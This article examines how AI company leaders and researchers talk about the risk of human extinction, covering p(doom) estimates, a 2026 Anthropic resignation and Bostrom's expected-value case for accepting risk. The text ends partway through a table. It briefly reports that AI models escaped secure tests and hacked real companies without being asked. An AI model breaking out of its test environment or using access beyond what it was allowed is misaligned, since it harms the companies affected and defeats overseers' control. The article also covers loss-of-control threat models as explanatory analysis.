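# AI developers and accelerationists on accepting a risk of human extinction

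## What it means to accept a risk of extinction

Since 2023, many leaders and employees of companies developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have said publicly that the technology could cause human extinction, and they have continued to develop it. They disagree about how likely extinction is and have different reasons for continuing. Outsiders often mistake one reason for another.

On 30 May 2023, the heads of leading laboratories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement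 Press Release* (2023). The statement commits nobody to slowing down and gives no probability, so a signatory could have thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand or one in three.

In September 2026 AI developers drew public controversy for warning of human extinction while continuing to build the technology. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, agreed with him and put the chance above 10% within ten years. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) contrasted these posts with the conduct of the companies, which were moving at full speed while asking governments for regulation. The next month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and told investors that its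 technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). In a letter in the same filing, the founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers (Mint, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

Some of these people have weighed a chance of extinction against the benefits and decided that the benefits are worth the risk, but others have said nothing of the kind. Telling them apart requires a few definitions.

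### What the words cover

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers or humanity intend. The fear of extinction comes largely from the possibility that someone will build superintelligence without aligning it.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), sets out the argument in three steps. First, machines could in principle far surpass humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, because evolution left human intelligence well short of any ceiling and thinking does not seem to need a biological brain. Second, engineers may build such machines fairly soon. Third, unless somebody makes sure that the machines' goals fit human ones, they may pursue other goals at human expense. Two older ideas support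 the third step. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the practical form of the orthogonality thesis in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their skills. He allows that a machine might master all of human moral philosophy without ever questioning its own purpose, but he doubts that this would happen easily.

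People in the field usually express their fear as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. No data set provides this probability, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field who puts his own figure at 10 to 20%, told CNN that anybody who offers such an estimate is "just making a wild guess". Axios reported the remark in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

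"Doom" also covers outcomes of very different severity. Extinction means that every human dies. Catastrophe is broader and would include an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people but left survivors who could rebuild. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop the AI systems their civilization runs on, and it need not kill anyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described two routes in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*. In the slow one, offices, governments and universities hand over one task after another to AI until people are too dependent to take the work back. In the fast one, machines treat humans as a threat and wipe them out.

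Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, worded his warning more carefully than most. If companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) included the remark, but Christiano expects only the loss of control, and he describes the death of most people, not everyone, as a possible result.

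Amodei's best-known figure is even vaguer. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, so either "badly" covers everything short of great success or he was speaking loosely. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes the phrase to include misuse and threats to societal systems as well as existential risks, but that is a journalist's interpretation. Extinction is at most part of the 25%, and Amodei did not say how large a part.

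### An estimate, a trade-off and indifference

Hubinger's figure is his estimate of how likely extinction is. Neither the estimate nor his job at an AI company shows how much risk he would accept if he were deciding for the world. Coxon said that researchers inside the laboratories see the hazards and continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, as The Next Web reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Amodei has called the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Someone who believes this does not see a world without the technology as an option, so the only question left is whether having a careful company in the race makes extinction less likely. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 25% if her company takes part and 27% if it withdraws can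 keep working there and still hold that humanity should not accept even a 1% risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) instead defends accepting the risk as a trade-off. He argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", because everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades and superintelligence might cure aging. He judges that benefit large enough to justify the danger, whether or not rival companies exist.

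Indifference to whether humans survive is harder to define. Some people think AI replacing humans could be acceptable or good, a view known as successionism. Others express milder views. Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%, said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it, which sounds more like resignation than preference. Aaronson wrote that he did not yet know whose side he would be on in a war between humanity and a godlike alien intelligence, and that he would at least like to hear the alien's case.

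To accept a risk, a person must first believe it is real. Jensen Huang, the co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses predictions that AI could soon destroy humanity as irresponsible and unscientific, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He and Hubinger disagree about the size of the risk. Bostrom and people who want to halt development disagree mainly about what could be gained by taking the risk, and only a claim like Bostrom's involves accepting the risk in return for something.

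### Aaronson's 2%

A person's acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of extinction at which they would still go ahead with AI development. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, Aaronson called it the "Faust parameter" and defined it as the greatest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

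Aaronson's reason was curiosity. He supposed that an AI clever enough to be terrifying would also be clever enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, find the true quantum theory of gravity and shed light on consciousness. Later in the post he wonders whether AI could also help with climate change, war and the other crises he fears, but he does not give that hope as his reason for accepting a 2% risk. Häggström reads him as accepting the risk in exchange for protection against those other threats, which is a more sober reason than the one Aaronson gave.

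Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2%, the risk he would tolerate, for a forecast. He replied that he had never offered it as one. He then forecast a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher probability that it plays a central role in saving humanity. On balance he favored proceeding with "extreme caution".

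Anyone who sets a threshold for acceptable risk also has to say whether it applies to each model or to AI development as a whole. Häggström points out that a company willing to run a 2% risk with one model would presumably run it again with the next, and that its competitors would do the same. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or slightly less than one half.

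### The break-even rule

How high a threshold makes sense depends on how much better the world would be if the project succeeded. The simplest way to work this out uses expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability that building superintelligence kills everyone. Give extinction a value of 0, call the value of never building it V₀, and call the value of success V₁. Building then has an expected value of

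p × 0 + (1 − p) × V₁ = (1 − p)V₁.

Never building has the value V₀. A risk-neutral chooser, who ranks gambles by expected value alone, goes ahead when (1 − p)V₁ is greater than V₀. Dividing both sides by V₁ and rearranging gives

p < 1 − V₀/V₁.

Someone who would accept a 20% chance of extinction must value success at more than 1.25 times the status quo, which means V₀/V₁ must be below 0.8. If the status quo is worth 100 and success is worth exactly 125, an 80% chance of success is also worth 100, so that person has no reason to prefer either course.

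| Chance of extinction accepted | Success must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times the status quo |
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

The multiples at the top of the table are small. Anyone who expects AI to abolish most disease and poverty will easily put the multiple above 1.25, so under this rule they should accept a 20% risk. Aaronson's 2% is cautious by the same rule. If he were risk-neutral, that limit would imply that he thinks answering all of humanity's greatest questions would make the world only about 2% better. More likely, he is risk-averse and gives more weight to losing everything than the rule does.

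Bostrom uses the same rule with years of life as the measure of value. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that after a success they would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Building then raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means p must be below about 97%. His general formula also includes quality of life, q. A person with a constant yearly chance m of dying can expect 1/m more years, so he in effect sets V₀ at q₀/m₀ and V₁ at q₁/m₁. The threshold becomes 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀), which depends heavily on the assumed gain. If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, at the same quality of life, the threshold would drop to 33%.

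The acceptable risk also depends on whose lives are counted. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in future. Counting them can raise V₀ a great deal, since humanity might have a long future even without superintelligence, but it could also go extinct from other causes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes such causes, among them nuclear war and engineered pathogens, as well as the option of waiting while safety improves. With illustrative numbers, accepting a risk of a few percent from AI can be a rational gamble for humanity. A government that cares mainly about its own survival would accept a higher risk from AI, because it faces more background danger than the species does.

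Assigning extinction a value of 0 is a moral judgment. A successionist may think that a world of machines without humans would have some value, E. The condition for going ahead then becomes p < (V₁ − V₀)/(V₁ − E). With the status quo at 100, success at 125 and a machine world at 50, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. If the machine world is worth as much as the status quo, the threshold reaches 100%. So two people who agree on the odds and on the benefits of success can still disagree about whether to build.

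These disagreements have led to four positions. Bostrom and others hold that the benefits are large enough to justify a substantial chance of extinction. Some developers make the counterfactual argument that others would build the technology anyway, so a careful developer lowers the total risk by taking part. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, doubt the danger or accept that machines may replace humans. Critics of all three positions maintain that no company may take this risk for everyone without their consent, even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms.

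## What AI company leaders and staff have said, and how literally to take it

Company leaders have rarely defended their position at nearly the length Bostrom has. Most of their statements are remarks on podcasts, at conferences and at product launches, often a sentence or two long, and reporters sharpened some of them in the retelling. The plainest statements came from Anthropic staff in September 2026.

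### Elon Musk and the stop button

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has repeatedly estimated the risk from AI. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he said there was "some chance that it will end humanity" and that he probably agreed with Hinton on about 10% or 20%. He added, "I think that the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario." TechRadar reported both remarks in *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. At an investment summit in Riyadh that October, he said AI was most likely going to be great, with perhaps a 10 to 20% chance "that it goes bad". xAI was reportedly in talks at the time to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes bad'*).

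While presenting Grok 4, a new version of xAI's chatbot, in July 2025, Elon Musk asked aloud whether such an intelligence would be bad or good for humanity. He expected it to be good, but said he would want to be alive to see AI arrive even if it turned out badly. He also called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying", as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

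Musk went furthest in July 2026, in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). She reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, and asked why he now seemed so relaxed. Musk replied that the risk was not zero, but that he had decided to look on the bright side because he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. At times, he thought that perhaps "we probably shouldn't press" a stop button even if one existed, since he considered incredible abundance for everyone the likeliest result. When Minton Beddoes asked again about the 10 to 20%, he answered that in the long run everyone is dead and the universe will end in heat death. She pointed out that ten years is not very long and asked whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds, and he said yes.

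Musk gave two reasons for carrying on with AI. The first, that nobody can stop it, doesn't involve accepting the risk, because it leaves him no choice. The second does, because he imagines a button that could stop AI and still leans toward letting it run. He hedged this view ("at times", "perhaps", "probably") and gave a weak reason for it, that a good outcome is the most likely one. That is true whenever the chance of disaster is below 50%, so the same reasoning would allow a 45% risk as easily as a 10% one. In March 2024 he had at least claimed that the good scenario outweighed the bad.

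Some coverage of the interview went further than Musk did. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* claimed in its headline that he accepted a 20% chance of annihilation, and reported that he had repeated his old estimate. In the transcript, Minton Beddoes brings up the figure each time, and Musk neither confirms nor retracts it. A Chinese account, 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, put his answer about the rocket in its headline. Someone who boards a rocket risks mainly his own life, so the answer shows how much danger Musk would accept for himself, but not how much he would impose on others.

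### Amodei, Pichai, Ibrahim and Altman

Dario Amodei's estimate has changed less than it might appear from a list of his quotations. In 2023 he gave a range of 10 to 25%, which Axios presented as his p(doom). The 25% he gave in September 2025 is the top of that range, and Axios noted that he had used the number before.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios", but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". According to Axios's summary, he reconciled the two by arguing that humanity becomes more likely to rally against the risk as it rises. So Pichai has two probabilities in mind: a high one for disaster if nobody reacts, and a lower one that allows for the reaction he expects. Most people who quote a p(doom) do not specify which they mean. An engineer who expects governments to step in could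 give a lower figure than a colleague while thinking the technology itself more dangerous. Pichai's optimism also depends on people noticing the danger in time to act, which they might not if AI systems slipped out of control quickly.

Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. When Fortune asked her in August 2026 how likely extinction was, she said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that was "just me guessing". Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, also reports that two questions keep her awake: whether the company is doing everything it can to reduce the risks, and whether it is doing everything it can to maximize the opportunity. She said that the two go hand in hand. That explains why she works on both, but not what she would do if reducing the risk meant giving up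 the opportunity.

Sam Altman signed the same statement. In early September 2026 he told G20 officials that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted quickly. That is a serious warning, but about harm far short of extinction.

### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years on pre-training, the stage in which a new model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would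 act as responsibly as they would.

Coxon is a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because Anthropic was known for its safety work, which he found sincere. But he came to believe that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervene or the industry slows down together. He also predicted that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report, gives these details from the Wall Street Journal and adds that Anthropic did not immediately comment.

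Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The "we" covers only the belief that extinction is possible, and he gave the estimate as his personal view. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but he admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on course to find one.

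Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's cognitive oversight team, posted a longer reply and stressed that he was not speaking for the company. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that concern rises with seniority. In his view, companies carry on because of commercial pressure and because they worry about less responsible competitors. He added that researchers lack a dependable technique for alignment and can at best "nudge AIs towards better behavior". As evidence, he cited recent cases in which models from several developers had hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies without being asked. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

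People in the industry had already asked for a slower pace. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan gives a later count of more than 1,300. Two days before Coxon's announcement, Pachocki wrote that racing toward AI that builds improved versions of itself was risky, and he favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable release.

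Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026), whose reporter wearily called it "another doomsday AI post" that left the public anxious and unsure what to do. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The writer Cal Newport was more shocked by the replies from current staff than by the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong, so people who have worked inside an AI laboratory can evidently misjudge what comes next.

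The size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon is right. Jan Leike made nearly the same complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and about a million people saw the warning in the first two days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to public anger about data centers, which had grown quickly in the meantime. He also cites the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it.

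### A second-hand story about 20% and 80%

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, has described a company founder accepting the risk far more bluntly than Musk has. In a November 2025 interview with the podcast host Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris said that someone asked a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies about a gamble with a 20% chance that everybody dies and an 80% chance of utopia. According to Harris, the man answered, "I would clearly accelerate and go for the utopia."

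The story is second-hand and unverified. Harris named neither the man nor the company, and did not make clear whether he heard the answer himself. Bartlett responded that a successful friend had told him almost the same thing about the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". Both versions may come from a single conversation, so the second may not be independent confirmation. Even if the story is accurate, we learn only how the co-founder answers a hypothetical question, not how likely he thinks extinction is. He may put the real chance at 2%, or at 40%.

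Harris also passed on the impressions of a friend who had interviewed many people at the top of these companies. When the friend pressed them on why they were building AI, they first said that it was inevitable, then that digital life would inevitably replace biological life, and finally that this would be a good thing anyway. The friend added that "they feel they'll die either way", which resembles the premise of Bostrom's argument, though the friend was describing a mood. Bartlett had heard from another acquaintance, a billionaire who knows several of the company heads, that some of them privately put the chance of disaster well above 5% and felt caught in a race.

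### The statements side by side

| Speaker and date | Words | Outcome named | Time span | On continuing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, May 2023 | Signed the *Statement on AI Risk* | Extinction | None | Nothing | Royle |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2023 | 10 to 25% (reported without his exact words) | p(doom) | None | Nothing reported | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, March 2024 | "some chance that it will end humanity" | Extinction | None | The positive scenario "outweighs the negative" | TechRadar |
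| Musk, October 2024 | "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad" | AI going bad | None | AI is "most likely going to be great" | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Sundar Pichai, head of Google, 2025 | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | p(doom) | None | Expects humanity to rally | Axios |
| Musk, July 2025 | "even if it wasn't going to be good" | A bad result for humanity | None | Would like "to be alive to see it happen" | Hetzner |
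| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" | Things going badly | None | 75% chance of "really, really well" | Axios |
| Musk, July 2026 | "It's not zero" | Risk from AI and robots | None | "we probably shouldn't press" a stop button | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind, August 2026 | "It's not zero" | Extinction | None | Reduce risks and maximize opportunity together | Royle |
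| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic, September 2026 | "it could kill us all" | Extinction | By the end of the decade | Left, and urged others to demand different conditions | Nolan |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" | Extinction | Ten years | Anthropic "is trying its best" | Axios |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic, September 2026 | "could cause human extinction" | Extinction | None | Commercial pressure and fear of rivals | Nolan |

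Musk has given the same 10 to 20% estimate for the end of humanity and for AI "going bad", and IBTimes UK reports that he gave it again in March 2025 for catastrophic outcomes in general. The range is more likely a stock answer that he gives whatever the exact question than a sign that he thinks almost anything that goes badly wrong with AI will end in extinction.

Hardly anyone gives a time span for the risk, and reporters do not always agree on the ones given. TechRadar gave Hinton's estimate in 2024 as 10% within 20 years, while Royle gives it as 10 to 20% within three decades. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) treated the remark as support for Hubinger, who was talking about a single decade.

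The difference is large. If the danger were the same every year, a probability P over T years would correspond to a yearly risk of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

Spread evenly, a 10% chance within ten years is about 1.05% a year, and a 10% chance within thirty years is about 0.35% a year. At Hubinger's minimum rate, the risk over thirty years would be 27%. The comparison is rough because the danger would probably cluster around the arrival of superintelligence, but two people who both say "10%" can still mean annual risks that differ by a factor of three.

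### How much a guess is worth

Hinton called such numbers wild guesses, and Ibrahim declined to guess at all. Axios observed that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The figures in the table also look like shorthand, because they are round numbers such as 10, 20 or 25%.

Experts also disagree far more widely than the table suggests. In 2024, TechRadar listed estimates of below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, 10% from Hinton and 20% from Yoshua Bengio, who are together known as the "godfathers of AI". The three have comparable knowledge of the field, but their estimates span a factor of at least a thousand. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put the figure at 99.999999%, a degree of confidence that would be hard to justify about almost any future event.

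A guess can still be informative. Someone who says 10% rejects both the view that extinction is a fantasy and the view that it is nearly certain, and that is precise enough for many decisions. A person with Aaronson's threshold of 2% doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 10% or 20%, since both are far too high, but does need to know whether Hinton or LeCun is closer to the truth.

Surveys of researchers offer a partial check, because they include many people who have never worked for Anthropic or OpenAI. AI Impacts, a research group, polled machine learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Nolan reports that the figure rose to 10% when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI. If both questions were about the same severe outcomes, the second figure should be lower, because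 losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause them. Either some respondents counted a loss of control in which nobody dies, or the change of wording alone doubled the answer.

The survey shows that roughly this level of worry was already common among researchers four years before Hubinger's post, but not what they think now, after the models of 2025 and 2026. At least one prominent researcher, Paul Christiano, has since become more worried. He long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor. He now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term."

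### Is the talk of extinction marketing?

Many people who read Hubinger's post thought it was a calculated attempt to stir up fear weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios reported that others saw it as a disastrous blunder. OpenAI drew similar suspicion when it revealed in July 2026 that its models had hacked another company during a test. Some observers pointed out that OpenAI also hoped to list its shares and had an interest in talking up the power of its tools, according to MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*. Investors may want a share of a product powerful enough to end the world, and customers may also trust a company that warns about its own product more than one that keeps quiet.

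The history of the warnings counts against the idea that companies invented them to sell products. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI. Stephen Hawking, who had no AI company, warned nearly a decade before ChatGPT that AI could end humanity. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, before Anthropic existed. But we can't infer from this history why a company repeats a warning today, because people can sincerely hold a belief for years and still notice that it has become good for business.

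The charge that warnings of extinction help sell AI fits Anthropic better than the industry as a whole, since Anthropic has built its business partly on a promise to put safety first. If fear sold AI in general, other companies would have reason to spread it too. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies the chips that AI companies depend on, calls predictions of extinction irresponsible. LeCun was working at Meta when he gave his estimate of less than 0.01%, and Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because they serve its business should also discount Huang's reassurances, since Nvidia would lose sales if governments acted on the fear.

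The people who left had less to gain. In 2025, Axios counted at least ten who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up shares in a company that may be worth $2 trillion is strong evidence that he means what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right, because the most frightened employees are the likeliest to leave.

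Hubinger's and Marks's statements would also make strange advertising. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, whereas a company that wanted to impress investors might hint at a dangerous power that only it could control. The political reaction didn't help the business either, since Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. Anthropic's stock-market filing also warns of existential risk, but it is harder to use as evidence for either side because US law requires companies to disclose the risks they face when they sell shares to the public. A long list of dangers also helps protect them if shareholders later sue.

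Coxon thinks the public record is biased in the opposite direction. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. Bartlett described a similar gap between the abundance that company heads promise in public and what he hears about their private conversations. If they are right, the figures in the table are lower than the speakers' real estimates. But both men are worried about AI themselves, and may remember frightened conversations better than calm ones. Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority would be easier to check, since an anonymous survey of a laboratory's staff, broken down by rank, would be enough.

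## The view that the benefits are worth the risk

Musk claimed in a single sentence that the good scenario outweighs the bad one, and he gave few details of either. Dario Amodei has described the good scenario at length, and Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how much risk it would justify.

### What supporters hope to gain

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines the years after powerful AI arrives if everything goes right. He uses "powerful AI" to mean the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He covers physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and government, and work and meaning. He thinks progress in biology could improve human life most directly.

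His case rests on how biologists have made progress so far. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that a shortage of talent limits progress. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that it could fit a century into one year, because cells take time to grow and experiments often need repeating.

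Amodei also thinks AI could double the human lifespan. In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, he argues that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling to 150 would be "on trend". At Davos in January 2025 he said AI might do this in five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

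The trend in life expectancy supports Amodei less than he suggests. Global life expectancy rose by about three months a year during the last century, and at that pace it would reach 91 in 2100 and 150 only in the middle of the 24th century. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026) makes this calculation and calls even the slower rise "almost certainly a fantasy". Amodei gets to 150 by assuming that lifespans double each century instead of growing by a fixed number of years. He concedes that the first doubling came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood and that the next would have to come from slowing aging.

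Supporters also hope for protection from other dangers. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help governments avoid war and defend against new biological weapons.

In his essay, Amodei doesn't weigh these benefits against a chance of extinction. He writes that he concentrates on the risks because they are the only obstacle between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. Someone could agree with him about that and still refuse to accept a 1% chance of killing everyone.

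### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom, a philosopher rather than an AI developer, does make the trade-off explicit. For two decades he was best known for arguing that humanity should prioritize preventing its own extinction. His 2026 paper responds in part to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else alive today will die within decades.

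Bostrom compares AI development to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison its opponents often make. A patient with severe coronary artery disease may have only months to live, with a small risk of dying each day that accumulates. A bypass operation could kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many healthier years. Unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette, she is not safe if she declines the operation, because she still has a fatal disease.

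The 97% limit in Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. He gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. The 1,400 years come from the death rate among healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.05 to 0.08% a year. If everyone's death rate stayed at 0.07% permanently, they would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Half would die within about 970 years, but some would live for several thousand. Bostrom considers the figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people now.

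If people lived to 150, the figure Amodei uses, the average person now alive would have about 120 years left. The limit would then be 1 − 40/120, or 67%, about midway between the 97% limit and the 33% limit that applies if success adds only 20 years of life.

The highest acceptable chance of extinction also depends on who would benefit and on what else could go wrong. If only one person in a hundred received the 1,400 years and everyone else lived a normal life, the average would be less than 54 years and the limit would fall from 97% to 25%. Some readers of the paper objected that death isn't the worst possibility, because a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If there were a 5% chance that everybody would spend 1,400 years in a condition ten times as bad as ordinary life is good, the limit would be 42%.

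Bostrom has warned against calling a 97% risk "acceptable". When a reader described his model that way, he replied that it shows only that launching would increase life expectancy under the stated assumptions. The model does not account for how evenly the gains are spread or whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fortieth.

The same reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to certain death for 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second deal monstrous, but it at least leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the first deal is worse. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people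 may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everybody had the same chance. These extra objections to the second deal are no reason to find the first one attractive.

### From whether to when

In practice, developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom therefore asks when to build superintelligence, rather than whether to. Let P be the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and let r be the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks that chance. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful launch.

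Waiting another year reduces the risk by about r × P. But a fraction m₀ of the population dies during that year, and those people had a 1 − P chance of reaching the benefits. In Bostrom's equations, the gain and the loss balance when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The small m₁ at the top gives people credit for the year they live through while they wait. If the risk is above P*, it is better to keep waiting, and if it is below P*, it is better to launch. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. For a risk that starts at 50%, his formula gives these results:

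| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
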